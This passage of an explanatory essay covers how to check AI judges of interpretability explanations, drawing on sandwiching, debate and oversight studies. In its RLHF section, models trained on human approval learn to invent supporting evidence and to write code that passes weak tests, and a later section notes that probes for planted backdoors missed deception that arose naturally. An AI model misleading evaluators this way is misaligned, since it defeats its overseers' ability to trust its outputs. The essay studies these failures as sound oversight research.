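The 29% in the main example is therefore the share of explanations that the experts would accept. If the experts had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, applying the Rogan–Gladen formula a second time would give 22% as the share that are correct. More labels from the same experts would bring the estimate closer to 29%. To reach 22%, the researcher would need to know the experts' error rates, which have to be measured against a more accurate reference than the experts.

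## What can be checked when no human knows the concept?

Researchers can still check whether an explanation predicts what the network does, and they can test the judge on similar features whose concepts somebody knows. They can't measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity on the unknown concept, because nobody can supply the labels.

Most of the relevant experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't do unaided.

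### Sandwiching

Researchers can't tell whether a method of supervision worked if nobody knows the right answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed practising with an approach called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model could do better than one group of people but worse than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the researchers use the experts' judgments only to score the result. Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, which had learned from a lot of medical text but often wrote like a random internet user.

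Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Five people answered exam questions from many fields, and another five answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. The researchers left out the best performer in each group because both had beaten the model without help.

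| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But the researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model, and nobody could give that feedback for a concept no human knows. Participants also accepted some confident false claims. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

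The same design would work for an interpretability judge. Lay raters would decide whether patches of tissue contain perinuclear halos. They could question the judge, ask it to justify its answers or have a second model criticise those answers, but they couldn't consult a pathologist or a textbook. Pathologists would label the same patches separately, and the researchers would compare the two sets of labels only after the lay raters had finished.

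Suppose there are 400 patches, and the judge is right about 320 of them.

| Who decides | Accuracy where the judge is right | Accuracy where the judge is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters alone | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Lay raters who always accept the judge's answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Lay raters who question the judge | 95% | 50% | 86% |

The raters who accept every answer from the judge score 25 points higher than they do alone, but they only match the judge's own 80%. A useful procedure has to help people notice the judge's mistakes, so researchers should separately report accuracy on the items the judge gets wrong.

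### Debate

A second model can expose a model's mistakes by arguing against it. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters, not the judges, could read. Over three rounds, each debater argued for one of two answers and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

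| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where nobody challenges a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues point out that without the quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. If two models debated an explanation of a tissue feature, software could provide a similar check on part of the question by verifying that the feature fired on one patch and not on another. It couldn't verify that the first patch contains a halo. The lay judge can see that patch as well as the debaters can, but lacks the skill to interpret it.

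Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared these two kinds of gap across nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models of equal or lower ability were the judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

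Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped all but the weakest judge when there was a hidden article. Without one, any gain was small. On text tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no statistically significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made the weakest judge worse. On image questions, it made no significant difference. Halo labelling is more like these tasks than the ones with a hidden article, so the large gains on the latter are a poor guide to what debate would do for lay raters.

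Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant argue for the answer it believed. Judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones, much like the lay raters who accept everything. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Both experiments used models far weaker than current ones, and neither trained the debaters to win. Such training could make debates more informative or more deceptive. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later study, was less encouraging. It tested simple forms of assistance on people who knew that a model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. Showing arguments for both answers helped in one experiment when the model was wrong. In another, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect.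 A reanalysis of earlier, more positive results suggested that they had depended partly on people knowing things the models did not. Lay raters would not have that advantage over a model that knows pathology.

### When models learn to win approval

Assistance can also make human judgments worse if developers train the assistant on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a system imitating them, rate highly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

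The training barely improved the models' accuracy but made people more likely to approve their outputs. The reading model went through two versions of the training, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one based on people's judgments of arguments for this task.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in approval of wrong outputs, in points |
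|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 41% and 48% | 23.5 |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 43% and 59% | 24.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31% and 46% | 18.3 |

Without being asked to, the reading model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

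More time would probably have helped these evaluators, who were competent readers and programmers working to a deadline, but it would not help lay raters recognise a halo. If developers trained a model to write explanations that lay raters approve, it could learn to write ones that sound right to them, and their approval would rise even if the explanations did not improve.

People with little confidence in their own answer seem especially vulnerable to false arguments. In the conversations studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims when the person's initial confidence was low. False arguments did relatively worse only against people who were already confident in the truth, which nobody can be about a concept that no human knows.

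### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

Another approach is to teach people the concept. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any human, so it may use ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four of the world's best players.

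They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activation space. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game, so the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones. With z⁺ for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a weaker one, they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t

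Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. The result is a simple direction that is more strongly present when AlphaZero follows its plan than when it doesn't. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them:

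- They looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which suggests that it learned the relevant idea late in training.
- They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that understood chess but chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- They trained that earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
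- They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates would survive both cuts.

The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

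| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than the reported error implies.

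The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The copy trained on random positions served as a control for the AI student, but the study describes no control for the grandmasters. Giving some players the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

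With such a control, successful learning would be good evidence that the examples share a pattern people can recognise in new cases. But people might have learned a simpler pattern that produces many of the same moves as the one the direction represents. Successful learning also would not validate a description of the concept. The researchers described some concepts themselves and warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully. They said it was not obvious what the examples of one concept had in common.

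A grandmaster's failure to learn a concept would prove even less, because the grandmasters had limited time and only four training puzzles per concept. Some real patterns may also be too complicated for anyone to learn from examples.

Researchers could run a similar test on a protein feature that has no name. Biologists would study some proteins that activate it and some similar ones that don't, then predict the feature's activity on new proteins. A control group would study examples from an unrelated feature. If the first group predicted more accurately, its members could help test written explanations of the feature, because they would have some idea of what the explanations should describe. But they would have learned the concept from the network's activations, so their labels would not be an independent check on the network.

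### From features people can check to features they can't

The most direct argument for trusting a judge on unknown concepts is extrapolation. A researcher validates the judge on everyday, specialist and planted features, finds that it does well on all of them, and then trusts it where no human knows the answers. Cotra similarly argues that oversight techniques that work across several domains and levels of human ability "stand a good chance of just continuing to work" when models pass the best humans.

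This argument has some merit, because a concept doesn't become harder for a model merely because humans haven't noticed it, and scientists routinely use instruments beyond the range in which they can check every reading. The argument is stronger if the judge's accuracy holds steady, rather than falling, as concepts go from everyday to specialist.

For language-model judges, however, the difference between known and undiscovered concepts does matter, because these judges learn from text that people wrote. Even if no pathologist takes part in the experiment, the judge has learned about halos from pathologists' descriptions in its training data. No such descriptions exist for an undiscovered concept. A better test would use concepts that experts discovered after the judge's training data ended. Researchers could record the judge's answers without telling it about the discovery, then score them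 against the experts' labels.

Features with known names may also be unrepresentative. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tried to detect human chess concepts in the layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers might store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, so the drop doesn't prove that they use unfamiliar ones. But a judge tested mainly on features with human names could be largely untested on the features that matter most to the network's play.

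A method that detects a deliberately planted behaviour can fail on one that arises naturally. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe had scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the probe did no better than chance.

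Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for their accuracy. The mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and judges favoured models that resembled them. Later that year, in a study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

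The danger is that agreement can stay high while accuracy collapses. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on explanations, with these invented error rates:

| | Features experts can check | Features nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that one is wrong when the other is | 60% | 80% |
| How often the judges agree | 92% | 84% |
| Share of their agreements that are wrong | 7% | 38% |

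A researcher could observe only the agreement rate in the second column. If it fell from 92% to 84%, the judges' shared verdicts would be wrong more than five times as often, but the fall would look like a modest loss of reliability.

Extrapolation can therefore help researchers choose which judge to try on unknown concepts, but it gives them little reason to believe a particular verdict. To believe a verdict, they need a test that the explanation itself could fail.

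### How to refute an explanation that nobody understands

A researcher can show that an explanation is wrong without knowing what the concept is for. Suppose a feature of a protein model fires on the amino acid cysteine in certain proteins, and a language model explains that the feature responds to "cysteine four positions after tryptophan", another amino acid. No biologist knows why this pattern would matter. But software can find it in new proteins, and the researcher can measure whether the feature fires there and not elsewhere.

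Changing the inputs on purpose is more informative. A rival explanation might be "cysteine four positions after any aromatic amino acid", a group that includes tryptophan and phenylalanine but not alanine. The two explanations make different predictions about an altered protein:

| Amino acid four positions before the cysteine | "After tryptophan" | "After any aromatic amino acid" |
|---|---|---|
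| Tryptophan (original) | Fires | Fires |
| Alanine | Silent | Silent |
| Phenylalanine | Silent | Fires |

Only the last row can separate them. A thousand more natural proteins with tryptophan in that position would fit both explanations equally well.

The researcher can also intervene on the network. If the feature is also supposed to help the model predict a hidden tryptophan, strengthening it should make that prediction more likely, and suppressing it should make it less likely. The researcher can use random features as a control, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did when they tested descriptions of how features affect a model's output. The researcher should write down the expected result before intervening, because almost any change in output can seem to fit a vague explanation afterwards.

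These tests don't require a concept label, but they do require an explanation precise enough to predict from. Schut and colleagues describe one of AlphaZero's concepts as, roughly, dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board. That description is too vague for a program to decide which positions qualify. A language-model judge could try, but a failed prediction might reflect an error by the judge rather than a wrong explanation. A successful prediction can also be misleading if the model that writes explanations and the model that judges them both use "halo" for any pale gap. Asking the first model to replace its terms with measurable properties, such as the width of the gap, would make this shared usage easier to notice.

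An explanation that passes many such tests could still fail the next one. It may also describe the network accurately without describing anything important in biology, since networks learn quirks of their training data as well as facts about proteins. Sometimes an experiment outside the network can show whether the biology is real. For example, *InterPLM* features suggested binding sites that no database had recorded. Annotators couldn't tell whether these sites were real, but a laboratory could test whether the proteins bind there.
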